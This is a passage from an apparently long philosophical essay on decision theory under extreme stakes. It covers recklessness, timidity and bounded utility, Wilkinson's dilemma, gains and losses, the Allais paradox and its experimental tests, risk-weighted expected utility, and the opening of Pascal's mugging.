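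Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop a related reply to the chain of ever larger and less happy populations that Derek Parfit made famous. They argue that some of the populations are only "almost better" than the ones before, and that "almost better", unlike "better", is not transitive. If we say that some of the devil's tickets are only almost better than the ones before, this is again a form of timidity, because timidity requires only that the earlier ticket be no worse than the later one.

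None of this settles how the dying person should answer the devil's next offer. A commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* recommends refusing at some arbitrary step, arguing that human motives were never going to be consistent. That would save her from the last ticket, but she could give no reason for stopping there rather than one trade earlier.

### Wilkinson's dilemma

Wilkinson presents a chain for moral choices, which he credits to Beckstead. It begins with saving one life for certain. The next lottery saves 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999, and the one after that saves 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999². To continue the chain, he needs a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this principle, there is a fixed fraction r, less than 1, such that whenever we multiply the probability of a payoff by r, we can make up for it by increasing the payoff enough. Multiplying by r enough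 times brings the probability below any positive number, so Minimal Tradeoffs and transitivity together imply recklessness.

Wilkinson concedes that many people would sooner reject Minimal Tradeoffs than accept recklessness, and that the only obvious drawback of rejecting it is that doing so clashes with intuition. He therefore also argues that rejecting the principle leads to one of two further problems.

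Suppose that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however many lives it might save. Could such a chance ever be better than a smaller certain benefit, such as saving one life?

If it could, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving some number of people, say a trillion, is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 gives a choice between a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁵ people and saving 1,000 for certain. By assumption, the gamble is no longer better. This change in ranking violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number does not change how they compare.

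If it could not, then even the smallest certain benefit is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of anything. We can construct a sequence of probabilities from one in a million up to 1, as finely spaced as we like. Somewhere in it there must be two neighbours such that no payoff at the lower probability is better than any payoff at the higher one, since otherwise a chain of trades would lead from the certain benefit to the long shot. Call the lower probability p and the higher one q. Wilkinson compares four lotteries:

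| Lottery | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 0 | Certain |
| L₁ | 10^(10^10) | p |
| L₂ | A tiny positive amount | q |
| L₃ | 10^(10^10) | q |

L₂ must rank above L₁. But L₂ is almost the same as getting nothing, and L₁ is almost the same as L₃, since p and q can be as close as we like. Starting from L₃, it is therefore worse to lose a tiny amount of probability than to lose nearly the whole prize. Wilkinson finds this absurd, and adds that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to apply such a ranking.

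One could object that a reckless theory is just as sensitive, because it treats a probability of zero very differently from one just above zero. Wilkinson replies that an impossible outcome differs in kind from a barely possible one, whereas p and q differ only in degree.

Of the two leading ways to avoid recklessness, bounding utility violates Scale Independence, while ignoring probabilities below a threshold can respect it but leads to the sudden jump. The violation seems easier to accept, because an agent with bounded utility becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, as many people think they should. Wilkinson accepts such caution about money or apples but not about moral value, because a further unit of moral value is by definition worth as much as any other. But utility can be bounded even if value is not, so the dispute is partly over whether caution about value is reasonable.

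### Double or nothing with the Earth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a chain with much larger risks. FTX later failed, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, 2024). Bankman-Fried told Cowen he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

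Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, because otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. Cowen took him to be willing to keep playing, and suggested that this would almost certainly end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After 10 rounds the expectation is 1.22 Earths, and the chance that anything survives is about 0.12 percent. After 100 rounds the expectation is about 7.2 Earths, but the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰. An agent who values Earths in proportion to their number always prefers one more round to stopping, so no number of rounds is best for her. If she never stops, she loses everything with probability 1.

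This game is much easier to refuse than the devil's trades. A drop from certainty to 51 percent is not slight, so someone can decline the first round without being timid or having a bounded utility function. If her utility is ln(1 + x), where x is the number of Earths, one Earth for certain has a utility of 0.69, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.56. She would play, though, if winning gave her three Earths instead of two.

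## The argument applied to losses

The government with linear utility accepts a 99.999 percent chance of killing 8 billion people because its utility has no ceiling, so a 0.001 percent chance of a large enough gain outweighs the likely deaths. Two other claims about losses are easily confused with this one. The first is that an agent would accept a huge certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a vaster one, which is true if her utility has no floor. The second is that she would take a 99.999 percent chance of a loss of any size to escape a smaller certain loss, when the best she can hope for is to lose nothing. This second result comes from having a floor, though it may sound like the most extreme result of unbounded utility.

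The examples below measure losses in deaths. No more people can die than exist, so readers who find the numbers too large can treat each unit as a new life of misery instead. The number of such lives has no obvious limit, and the arithmetic is the same.

### Accepting a certain loss to avoid a tiny risk

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday party to avoid infecting her grandfather. Her mother will be deeply disappointed, and the sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, but giving her grandfather a deadly disease would be far worse. Russell asks how far such reasoning applies when the probability is negligible and the possible loss is trillions of lives.

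For an agent who maximises expected utility, the answer depends on whether her utility has a floor. Let D(n) be the disutility of losing n lives, meaning how far it takes her below the baseline. Losing m lives for certain is better than a chance p of losing n lives if

D(n) > D(m) / p.

If disutility is linear, so that D(n) = n, losing a million lives for certain is better than a 0.001 percent chance of losing more than 10¹¹ lives. If the chance is only one in a trillion, the certain loss is better only if the possible loss is more than 10¹⁸ lives.

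Beckstead and Thomas call a theory negatively reckless if, for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite loss y so great that suffering x for certain is better than a chance p of suffering y. Russell calls this property "Negative Fanaticism". The same proof as for gains shows that an expected utility maximiser is negatively reckless exactly when her utility is unbounded below.

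Beckstead and Thomas think that, for many sources of value, negative recklessness is about as counterintuitive as the positive version, though it may seem more reasonable because it resembles buying insurance. In the example, a million people die, even though there was a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that sparing them would have led to no loss.

### Gambling to escape a certain loss

Suppose an agent must either lose m lives for certain or take a 99.999 percent chance of losing a larger number, n. In the remaining 0.001 percent of cases she loses nothing, so neither option offers a gain.

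If her disutility from losing n lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), it approaches 1 without reaching it, so the gamble's expected disutility is below 0.99999 for every n. Losing 2 × 10¹⁵ lives for certain has a higher disutility, about 0.999995. She therefore prefers the gamble however large n is. The same happens whenever the certain loss is more than about 10¹⁵ lives, because its disutility is then so close to 1 that a 0.001 percent chance of avoiding it matters more to her than any number of further deaths.

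An agent whose utility has no floor would refuse some of these gambles. For any certain loss of m lives, there is an n for which D(n) is greater than D(m)/0.99999, and a gamble that threatens n deaths is then worse than the certain loss. Suppose again that the certain loss is 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. With linear disutility, the gamble becomes worse once it threatens about 20 billion more deaths than the certain loss, an increase of 0.001 percent. With a disutility of ln(1 + n), the increase must be about 0.035 percent.

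The agent with a floor also does too little to prevent disasters. For her, losing a million lives has a disutility of about 0.0001, while a 0.001 percent chance of losing any number of lives has an expected disutility below 0.00001. She would therefore rather take a 0.001 percent chance of losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives than lose a million for certain.

Both choices result from what Beckstead and Thomas call negative timidity, on which a slight fall in the probability of a loss sometimes makes up for any increase in its size. However close we require two probabilities to be, there are two that close, p and a smaller q, and a finite loss x, such that a chance p of x is no better than a chance q of any finite loss, however great. In the example, p is 1, q is 0.99999 and x is 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. The closer the probabilities must be, the larger x must be. If p is 1 and q is one trillionth less, a loss of more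 than about 10²² lives is enough.

An agent who wants to avoid both negative recklessness and negative timidity must give up transitivity, as in the original trilemma. We can see why by reversing the devil's trades and replacing the happy years with years of misery. A person starts with less than one chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ years. Each trade makes the possible suffering ten times shorter and raises its probability by about a thousandth of its current level. Every trade looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them she is certain to suffer for a year. If her disutility for x years of misery is x/(x + 100), she refuses the first trade, because to her 10⁴⁹ ⁹⁹⁹ years of misery are practically as bad as ten times as many.

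### The four combinations of ceiling and floor

The table shows how an expected utility maximiser responds to each of the three choices. "Large enough" always means large enough given the other numbers in the choice.

| Limits on utility | Risk a vast loss for a 0.001% chance of a gain? | Accept a certain loss to avoid a 0.001% chance of a vaster one? | Take a 99.999% chance of a vaster loss to escape a certain one? |
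|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, no floor | Yes, if the gain is large enough | Yes, if the vaster loss is large enough | No, if the vaster loss is large enough |
| No ceiling, floor | Yes, and a single gain can be enough for losses of every size | No, if the certain loss is large enough | Yes, however vast the other loss, if the certain loss is large enough |
| Ceiling, no floor | No, whatever the gain, if the possible loss is large enough | Yes, if the vaster loss is large enough | No, if the vaster loss is large enough |
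| Ceiling and floor | No for some gambles, whatever the gain | No, if the certain loss is large enough | Yes, however vast the other loss, if the certain loss is large enough |

Anyone who dislikes the government's gamble should like a utility function with a floor but no ceiling even less. Suppose each life gained adds 1 to utility, while losing n lives subtracts 10¹⁰ × n/(n + 10¹⁰). The first few deaths subtract about 1 each, but no loss can subtract more than 10¹⁰. A 0.001 percent chance of gaining 10¹⁵ lives then outweighs a 99.999 percent chance of losing any number of lives. If the function had no floor, a large enough loss would outweigh that prize, and someone tempting the government to gamble would have to offer a larger one.

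### Why a floor is harder to believe than a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas are more doubtful of a lower bound on utility than of an upper one, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Suppose the disutility of n miserable lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), and distant galaxies already contain 10¹⁵ such lives. A billion more miserable lives on Earth would add about 10⁻¹¹ to the total disutility, a tenth of what a single miserable life would add if there were no others in the universe.

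A defender of the floor could reply that it applies to utility and not to value, because the agent is risk-seeking about value when things are very bad. This means she prefers some gambles to a certain outcome with the same expected value. Beckstead and Thomas agree that strong enough risk seeking can produce a floor on utility even if badness has no limit.

But this defence is weaker than the corresponding defence of a ceiling. A ceiling makes an agent cautious when she already has a great deal to lose, which many people admire, whereas a floor makes her eager to gamble when the possible losses are enormous. Suppose x happy years have a utility of x/(x + 100), and x years of misery have a utility of −x/(x + 100). A person with this utility function faces a fair coin toss that will bring 10¹⁰ years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. She would accept 10⁸⁰ years of misery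 on heads instead in return for one more minute of happiness on tails. The extra misery lowers her utility on heads by only 10⁻⁸, while the extra minute raises her utility on tails by nearly twice as much.

A taste for risk does not have to go this far. An agent with a disutility of ln(1 + n) for losing n lives prefers an even chance of losing a million lives to losing 1,000 for certain, which is a strong preference for gambling. Yet her disutility has no upper bound, and she would refuse the gamble if it put more than 1,002,000 lives at risk.

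Ignoring small probabilities can produce an even stranger kind of risk seeking. If an agent ignores chances below some threshold except to break ties, then a chance of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives that falls just below the threshold is no worse than a chance of one miserable life that falls just above it. Beckstead and Thomas observe that, near the threshold, increasing risk is then infinitely more important than increasing expected value, and they do not think this view is tenable.

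Lowering the floor reduces one problem but worsens the other. If we replace 10¹⁰ with 10²⁰ in the disutility function, the agent accepts a 99.999 percent chance of unlimited loss only to avoid a certain loss of more than about 10²⁵ lives. But she will now accept the certain loss of almost 10¹⁵ lives to avoid a 0.001 percent chance of a large enough loss.

### Could utility have a ceiling but no floor?

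If a lower bound on utility is hard to believe, one might bound utility above but not below. This is consistent, as the function 1 − e⁻ˣ shows. An agent with such a utility function can refuse to risk everything for a tiny chance of a prize, and she never treats further suffering as practically irrelevant.

Russell says that positive and negative fanaticism naturally go together, though this is not logically inevitable. If a tiny chance is worth taking because it could produce large numbers of happy people, then large numbers of suffering people are the corresponding evil. Someone who wants a ceiling on value but no floor has to explain why numbers eventually stop mattering for happiness but not for misery. She might appeal to the common belief that preventing misery is more urgent than creating happiness. But that belief supports giving misery more weight, which we could do without a ceiling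 by counting each miserable life as being as bad as a hundred happy lives are good.

What the ceiling applies to also matters. Suppose it applies only to happy lives, so that x happy lives have a utility of 10¹⁰ × x/(x + 10¹⁰), while each miserable life subtracts 1. A civilisation with 10¹² happy lives and a million miserable ones then has a utility of nearly 10¹⁰. If it grows 100,000 times larger in the same proportions, the extra happy lives add almost nothing, but the miserable lives now number 10¹¹, and the agent would prefer that nobody had existed. She can avoid this by adding up the happiness and misery first and applying the ceiling to the total, which makes the larger civilisation better than the smaller one.

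Even then, the ceiling makes her extremely cautious. Suppose a positive total of V has a utility of 10¹⁰ × V/(V + 10¹⁰), while a negative total counts in full. A 0.001 percent chance of 10¹⁵ miserable lives then outweighs a 99.999 percent chance of any number of happy lives, so she would rather nobody existed than take the gamble. If her utility were linear, slightly more than 10 billion happy lives would make the gamble worth taking.

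Leaving out the floor also creates a problem with infinitely bad outcomes. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, a negatively reckless agent would accept the loss to avoid that probability of some long enough, but finite, period of misery. Eternal misery is worse than any finite period, so she would accept any finite loss to avoid any chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas derive the same kind of obsession with infinite rewards from positive recklessness, and note that negatively reckless agents face similar problems.

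A ceiling alone is therefore only a partial answer for someone who objects to letting tiny probabilities decide what to do. That person will probably also object to letting a million people die to remove a 0.001 percent risk of disaster, and only a floor rules out that choice for every possible disaster. But an expected utility maximiser with a floor must sometimes accept a near-certain loss, however large, when the only alternative is a smaller loss for certain. Letting the million die is easier to defend than accepting the near-certain loss, because it lowers the expected number of deaths when the possible disaster is large enough.

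## The Allais paradox and the preference for certainty

Someone who refuses the devil's first trade can explain that she has a year of life for certain and does not want to risk it. Many people value certainty in this way. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 and published the next year. The common answers conflict with expected utility theory whether or not utility has a ceiling. If these answers are reasonable, premise 1 of the reductio is false, and one might hope to avoid recklessness while keeping utility unbounded.

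### Allais's two choices

The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. (Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs.) Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second.

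No utility function fits both answers. Preferring the certain million means that

u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides gives

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the 10 percent chance in the second choice means that

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

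The two results contradict each other whatever the shape of u, so neither diminishing marginal utility nor an upper bound on utility can explain the common answers. Anyone who wants to accommodate those answers has to change the rule for combining utilities with probabilities or redescribe the outcomes.

These answers violate the independence axiom. The American statistician Leonard Savage made this easy to see by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

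| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| The gamble against it | 0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1M | $1M | 0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0 | $5M | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. If we ignore those tickets, both choices are between $1 million on each of the first eleven tickets and $5 million on ten of them with nothing on the other. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both choices.

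Allais put one or more problems of this kind to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage's answers violated the theory he was defending. He later wrote that he had changed his mind on reflection and now preferred the million for certain and, in the other choice, the 11 percent chance of a million.

Hagen pointed out in 1972 that the probabilities in the table can be assigned to tickets in other ways, as Mongin recounts in *The Allais Paradox* (2018), a history of the debate. If the 10 percent chance of $5 million falls on tickets 91 to 100, deleting the tickets that pay the same no longer leaves two identical choices. This makes the table less persuasive, but it doesn't affect the algebra above, which uses only the probabilities.

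Nor does the conflict depend on certainty. At the same conference a French engineer named Morlat offered an example in which every option carries some risk of the guillotine:

| Choice | Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cautious | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First | Bold | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second | Cautious | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
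| Second | Bold | 50% | – | – | 50% |

In both choices, the bold option adds one percentage point to the risk of death and replaces a 50 percent chance of 2,000 francs with a 50 percent chance of a million. Morlat reported that many reasonable people were cautious in the first choice and bold in the second, because risks of 49 and 50 percent seemed nearly the same to them. An expected utility maximiser must choose the same way in both.

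### Why Allais thought the common answers were rational

Economists now mostly cite the paradox as evidence that expected utility theory misdescribes behaviour. Mongin argues that Allais's point was instead about whether a rational person should maximise expected utility. That was the question in dispute at the conference, where almost everyone already agreed that real people do not. The economist Paul Samuelson, one of the theory's strongest defenders, said so outright.

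Allais thought rationality under risk required three things: a consistent ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for any lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance for some. Expected utility does not follow from these requirements. To show that it could even conflict with good judgement, he appealed to the choices of people whom everyone regards as rational.

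Allais gave two reasons for making the choices named after him. The first is that a very prudent person values a guarantee. She takes the certain million because the alternative might leave her with nothing, but the second choice offers no guarantee, so she may as well go for the bigger prize. The second reason is that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so we cannot value some of the tickets without looking at the rest. Eleven tickets that pay a million are worth more when the other 89 also pay a million, because together they make the million certain.

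Allais applied similar reasoning to long shots. He asked who could call a man irrational for accepting one gamble because it makes a large gain practically certain and refusing another because it makes his ruin practically certain. Suppose such a man can choose between a near-certain £2 million and a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds (10¹⁸). He prefers the £2 million, even though the long shot has an expected payoff of £1 billion.

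This example is weaker than the original paradox because it is compatible with expected utility. If the man owns £100,000 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, gaining £2 million adds about 3 to his utility. Gaining a quintillion pounds would add about 30, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds only 0.00000003 to his expected utility. For him to prefer the one-in-a-billion chance, the prize would need to have about 1.3 billion digits. Allais's claim counts against unbounded utility only if it means that the prudent man may refuse even a chance of that prize.

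Whether Allais's account of prudence supports the stronger claim depends on how we read it. He thought that prudent people first fix the largest loss they will accept, then compare a gamble's expected psychological value with their chance of ruin. If they weigh one against the other, an unlimited prize can outweigh even a 99.9999999 percent chance of ruin. If instead they refuse any gamble whose chance of ruin is above, say, 5 percent, they are not reckless. But they may then accept a 5 percent chance of ruin for a good enough prize and yet refuse a 5.1 percent chance for any prize, which is a form of timidity.

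### The defence of independence

Samuelson's defence was that only one outcome of a lottery can happen, so the tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice. Allais replied that Samuelson was reasoning as if the person already knew part of the result. Before the draw, the person is choosing between whole lotteries, which include those 89 tickets.

*The Allais Paradox*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, answers with a money pump. The first choice is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and the second is between a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000. The second choice multiplies each chance of winning in the first by 0.34, so expected utility again requires choosing the same prize in both. Economists call this a common-ratio problem. Allais's original is called a common-consequence problem because its two choices differ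 only in the prize on the tickets where both options pay the same amount.

Suppose a host rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise he checks a switch five minutes later. If the switch is at A, he pays $24,000, and if it is at B, he pays $27,000 with probability 33/34. The switch starts at A. Before the roll, a player who gives the common answers prefers a 33 percent chance of $27,000 to a 34 percent chance of $24,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 34 or less, A guarantees her $24,000, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

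A day later, in *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky raised the stakes to 24,000 lives and asked whether the player would give up one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back. He argued more generally that an outcome that is certain at one time is only probable at another. Anyone who gives special weight to certainty will therefore change her preferences as chance events rule out other possibilities, and someone who foresees the change can exploit it.

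Readers of the two posts found gaps in this argument. One asked why the player would pay to switch to B if she knows she will later pay to switch back to A. If she looks ahead, she leaves the switch alone and loses no money. Another pointed out that the pump works only once, because the host would have to take away her certain $24,000 to start again, and she would refuse. A player might also move the switch to B and leave it there because she chose the whole plan at noon. This resembles Allais's reply to Samuelson, and the economist Mark Machina later defended Allais's answers in a similar way.

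A player who looks ahead avoids the money pump but ends up with the option she ranked lower at noon. One who sticks to her plan also avoids it, but she must turn down a guaranteed $24,000 when she would prefer to take it. The money pump does not prove that her preferences are irrational, but it shows that she cannot simply act on each preference as it arises.

Other readers protested that certainty has a utility of its own. Yudkowsky answers that utilities belong to outcomes, and certainty is not an outcome. A feeling of reassurance is one, and he has no objection to someone paying for it in a casino, but he thinks it should not decide what happens to other people's lives. He also notes that people do not always favour certainty. They usually take a sure $400 over a gamble with an 80 percent chance of $500 and a 20 percent chance of $300. But they usually gamble when the same final sums are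 presented as losses, with people asked to imagine that they are $500 richer and must either lose $100 or take a 20 percent chance of losing $200.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful version of the readers' protest. If the bad result of the first gamble is "nothing, and regret at having passed up a million", rather than merely nothing, the contradiction disappears. But if getting a million has a utility of 1 and getting $5 million has a utility of 2, the regret must be more than nine times as bad as the million is good. Critics also worry that if any feature of a choice can become part of its outcomes, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Nor does regret prevent recklessness, because it makes the losing outcome worse by only a finite amount, which a large enough prize can outweigh.

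Yudkowsky advises comparing the difference in utility between $24,000 and nothing with 33 times the difference in utility between $27,000 and $24,000, and giving the same answer in both choices. He suggests logarithmic utility and recommends the safer option to anyone who would double their assets by gaining $24,000. This is a mistake, because a person with $24,000 and logarithmic utility should choose the chance of $27,000 both times. With logarithmic utility, the safer option is better only for someone who owns less than about $550.

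### What experiments can settle

If people gave the common answers by mistake, they should withdraw them once they understand the case against them. Mongin describes several early experiments that tested this. In 1968 MacCrimmon gave businessmen written arguments for and against their answers and then interviewed them. Many moved towards independence, but the interviewer may have talked them into it. Slovic and Tversky (1974) held no interviews. They showed each of 29 people an argument against their first answers and then offered the choices again, and 17 finished with Allais's answers. In a second experiment, people rated the arguments before choosing, and their ratings conflicted with their choices.

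Mongin would like experimenters to go further and identify as rational the people whose choices agree with general rules they endorse. He cites a 2017 doctoral thesis by Eli that did this and found more supporters of a certainty rule than of expected utility in the selected group. This is some evidence that the common answers can survive reflection, but not that they are correct, since someone can consistently follow a bad rule.

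The pattern is also less common than its fame suggests. In the main experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, the share of people who violated expected utility ranged from 27 to 61 percent and was usually below 43 percent. The result also depends heavily on the numbers used. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 81 earlier common-consequence experiments. In the 34 that used Allais's probabilities, the share of people giving his answers was 17 percentage points higher than the share giving the opposite pair. In the other 47, the opposite pair was more common by 3 points.

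They then ran their own experiment with 2,102 people aged 18 to 31, whom they recruited online. One set of questions offered

- $27 for certain, or a 90 percent chance of a larger prize;
- $27 for certain, or a 9 percent chance of a larger prize and a 90 percent chance of $27;
- a 10 percent chance of $27, or a 9 percent chance of a larger prize.

Comparing answers to the top and bottom questions tests for the common-ratio effect, and comparing answers to the middle and bottom questions tests for the common-consequence effect. Participants stated how large the prize had to be for the two options to be equally attractive, and later chose between similar options. The stated amounts are useful because random errors in pairs of choices can create or hide an effect. The experiment covered 20 combinations of probabilities, and each participant saw four of them.

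McGranaghan and colleagues found both of Allais's effects at probabilities close to the classic ones. The common-ratio effect faded as the probabilities in the third question came closer to those in the first. The common-consequence effect reversed when the larger prize was unlikely. In one such case, people could trade a certain $9 for a 90 percent chance of $9 and a 3 percent chance of a larger prize. In a second trade, they could give up a 10 percent chance of $9 for a 3 percent chance of the larger prize. They tended to demand a bigger prize in the second trade, although only the first required giving up a guarantee. Individuals varied a great deal, and the most common combination of responses accounted for only 15 percent of observations.

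Results like these are relevant to the argument from prudence, which relies on our sense that a guarantee deserves special weight. If that sense reflected a stable value, it should not reverse when we change the probabilities. Such results cannot establish whether rationality requires independence. The experiment also provides much less evidence about tiny chances of vast prizes, because the certain amounts ranged from $9 to $27, only one participant in five received a bonus based on their answers, and the larger prize always had at least a 3 percent chance.

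### Why a weight on certainty does not prevent recklessness

Suppose Allais's answers are reasonable after all. The most developed theory that permits them is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, begins with the utility of the worst, and adds each further improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes,

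REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that occur in only a small share of cases get less weight than their probability. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning $5 million has a utility of 2.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
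| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble against it | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent gives Allais's answers. She would do so whenever $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as a million.

Yudkowsky's switch would not trap her, because squaring all the chances leads her to the same answer in both of his choices. With Savage's tickets, however, she prefers the certain million to the gamble, but would prefer the gamble if she learned that the winning ticket was among the first eleven, because the gamble would then be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She would therefore pay not to find out before choosing. One standard objection to theories that give up independence is that they can lead people to refuse free information.

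Whatever we make of that objection, she is still reckless if her utility is unbounded. She prefers a chance p of a prize g, and otherwise b, to a certain outcome c under the same condition as an expected utility maximiser, with r(p) in place of p:

u(g) − u(b) > [u(c) − u(b)] / r(p).

As long as r(p) is above zero, some prize is large enough. In the government's gamble with 8 billion lives, caution only raises the price:

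| Risk function | Lives the prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| r(p) = p² | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| r(p) = p³ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| r(p) = p¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁵⁹ |

Buchak's formula allows r(p) to be zero below some threshold, since r only has to start at 0, end at 1 and never decrease. But an agent with such a function ignores small chances of gain altogether, and ignoring them is a different reply to the problem than caring about certainty.

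Allais himself proposed adjusting expected utility for a lottery's riskiness, using its standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the possible results are) and its skewness. A simple rule of this kind is expected utility minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. With the same utilities as before, it produces Allais's answers. It also blocks recklessness, because the standard deviation of a long shot grows in proportion to the prize. But it implies, absurdly, that any chance below about 8 percent of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is worse than having nothing for certain, and that a bigger prize makes the gamble worse. The agent would turn down a free lottery ticket, which violates Allais's own requirement that a rational person prefer better chances of better payoffs.

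A last possibility is to give certainty absolute priority, so that no gamble is ever better than a guaranteed good. This agent refuses the devil's first trade whatever he offers, and strictly speaking she is not reckless, since recklessness involves giving up a certain payoff. But she would also keep a guaranteed penny rather than take a 99.9999 percent chance of saving a million lives. Her rule protects only guaranteed goods, so if God's ticket had worked with probability 0.999 instead of 1, it would have allowed every later trade in the chain that Beckstead and Thomas describe. The victims in Dai and Yudkowsky's example start with an 80 percent chance of a long life, so the rule would never apply to them.

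Few things in life are guaranteed, so we could extend the priority given to certainty to what Allais called "practical certainty", by covering any good that is at least 99.9 percent likely. The agent would then refuse to let a 99.9 percent chance of a long life fall to 99.8 percent, however much longer the life became. But someone who started with only a 99.8 percent chance could still trade it away, step by step, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much longer life.

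## Pascal's mugging and how likely such gambles are

In the gambles described so far, the agent knows the odds. The devil tells the dying person how likely each ticket is to work, and Savage's table shows what each ticket pays. Outside such examples, people must judge for themselves how likely a promise of an enormous reward is to come true. Perhaps a sensible person would always judge the chance too small to act on, in which case unbounded utility would do little harm in practice. Pascal's mugging is the standard test of this idea.

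### From an infinite prize to a finite one

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity of happiness, and if not, she has lost only some finite pleasures. If God's existence has probability p and piety costs c, the expected utility of belief is

p × ∞ − c = ∞

for every p above zero. No finite benefit of unbelief can compete with that.

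One difficulty is that half of infinity is still infinity, so someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected utility as a firm believer. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a way to distinguish such chances. If an eternity in heaven is worth kω, where ω is an infinite number that we can multiply like any other, a chance p of it is worth pkω, so tossing the coin halves the value.

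A second difficulty is that there are many possible gods. For every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who rewards something else, such as the "Professor God" in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), who admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky thinks the possibility of rival gods defeats the original wager, because if all the rewards are infinite and therefore equal, it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

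His own case has finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The carets are Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation.

| Number | How to build it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3) | 7,625,597,484,987 |
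| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3) | A tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | See below |

The number 3^^^^3 appears in a sequence that starts with 3, where each new number is a tower of threes as high as the number before. The second number is 3^^3, the third is 3^^^3, and the one at position 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for an AI built to maximise expected utility, which would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger. Yudkowsky himself would not pay, but he could not say what rule justified his refusal.

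*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a promise and uses much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times the wallet's contents at perhaps 1 in 1,000. He thinks a return of 2,000 times the contents is far less likely, since he doubts the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite amount of happy life.

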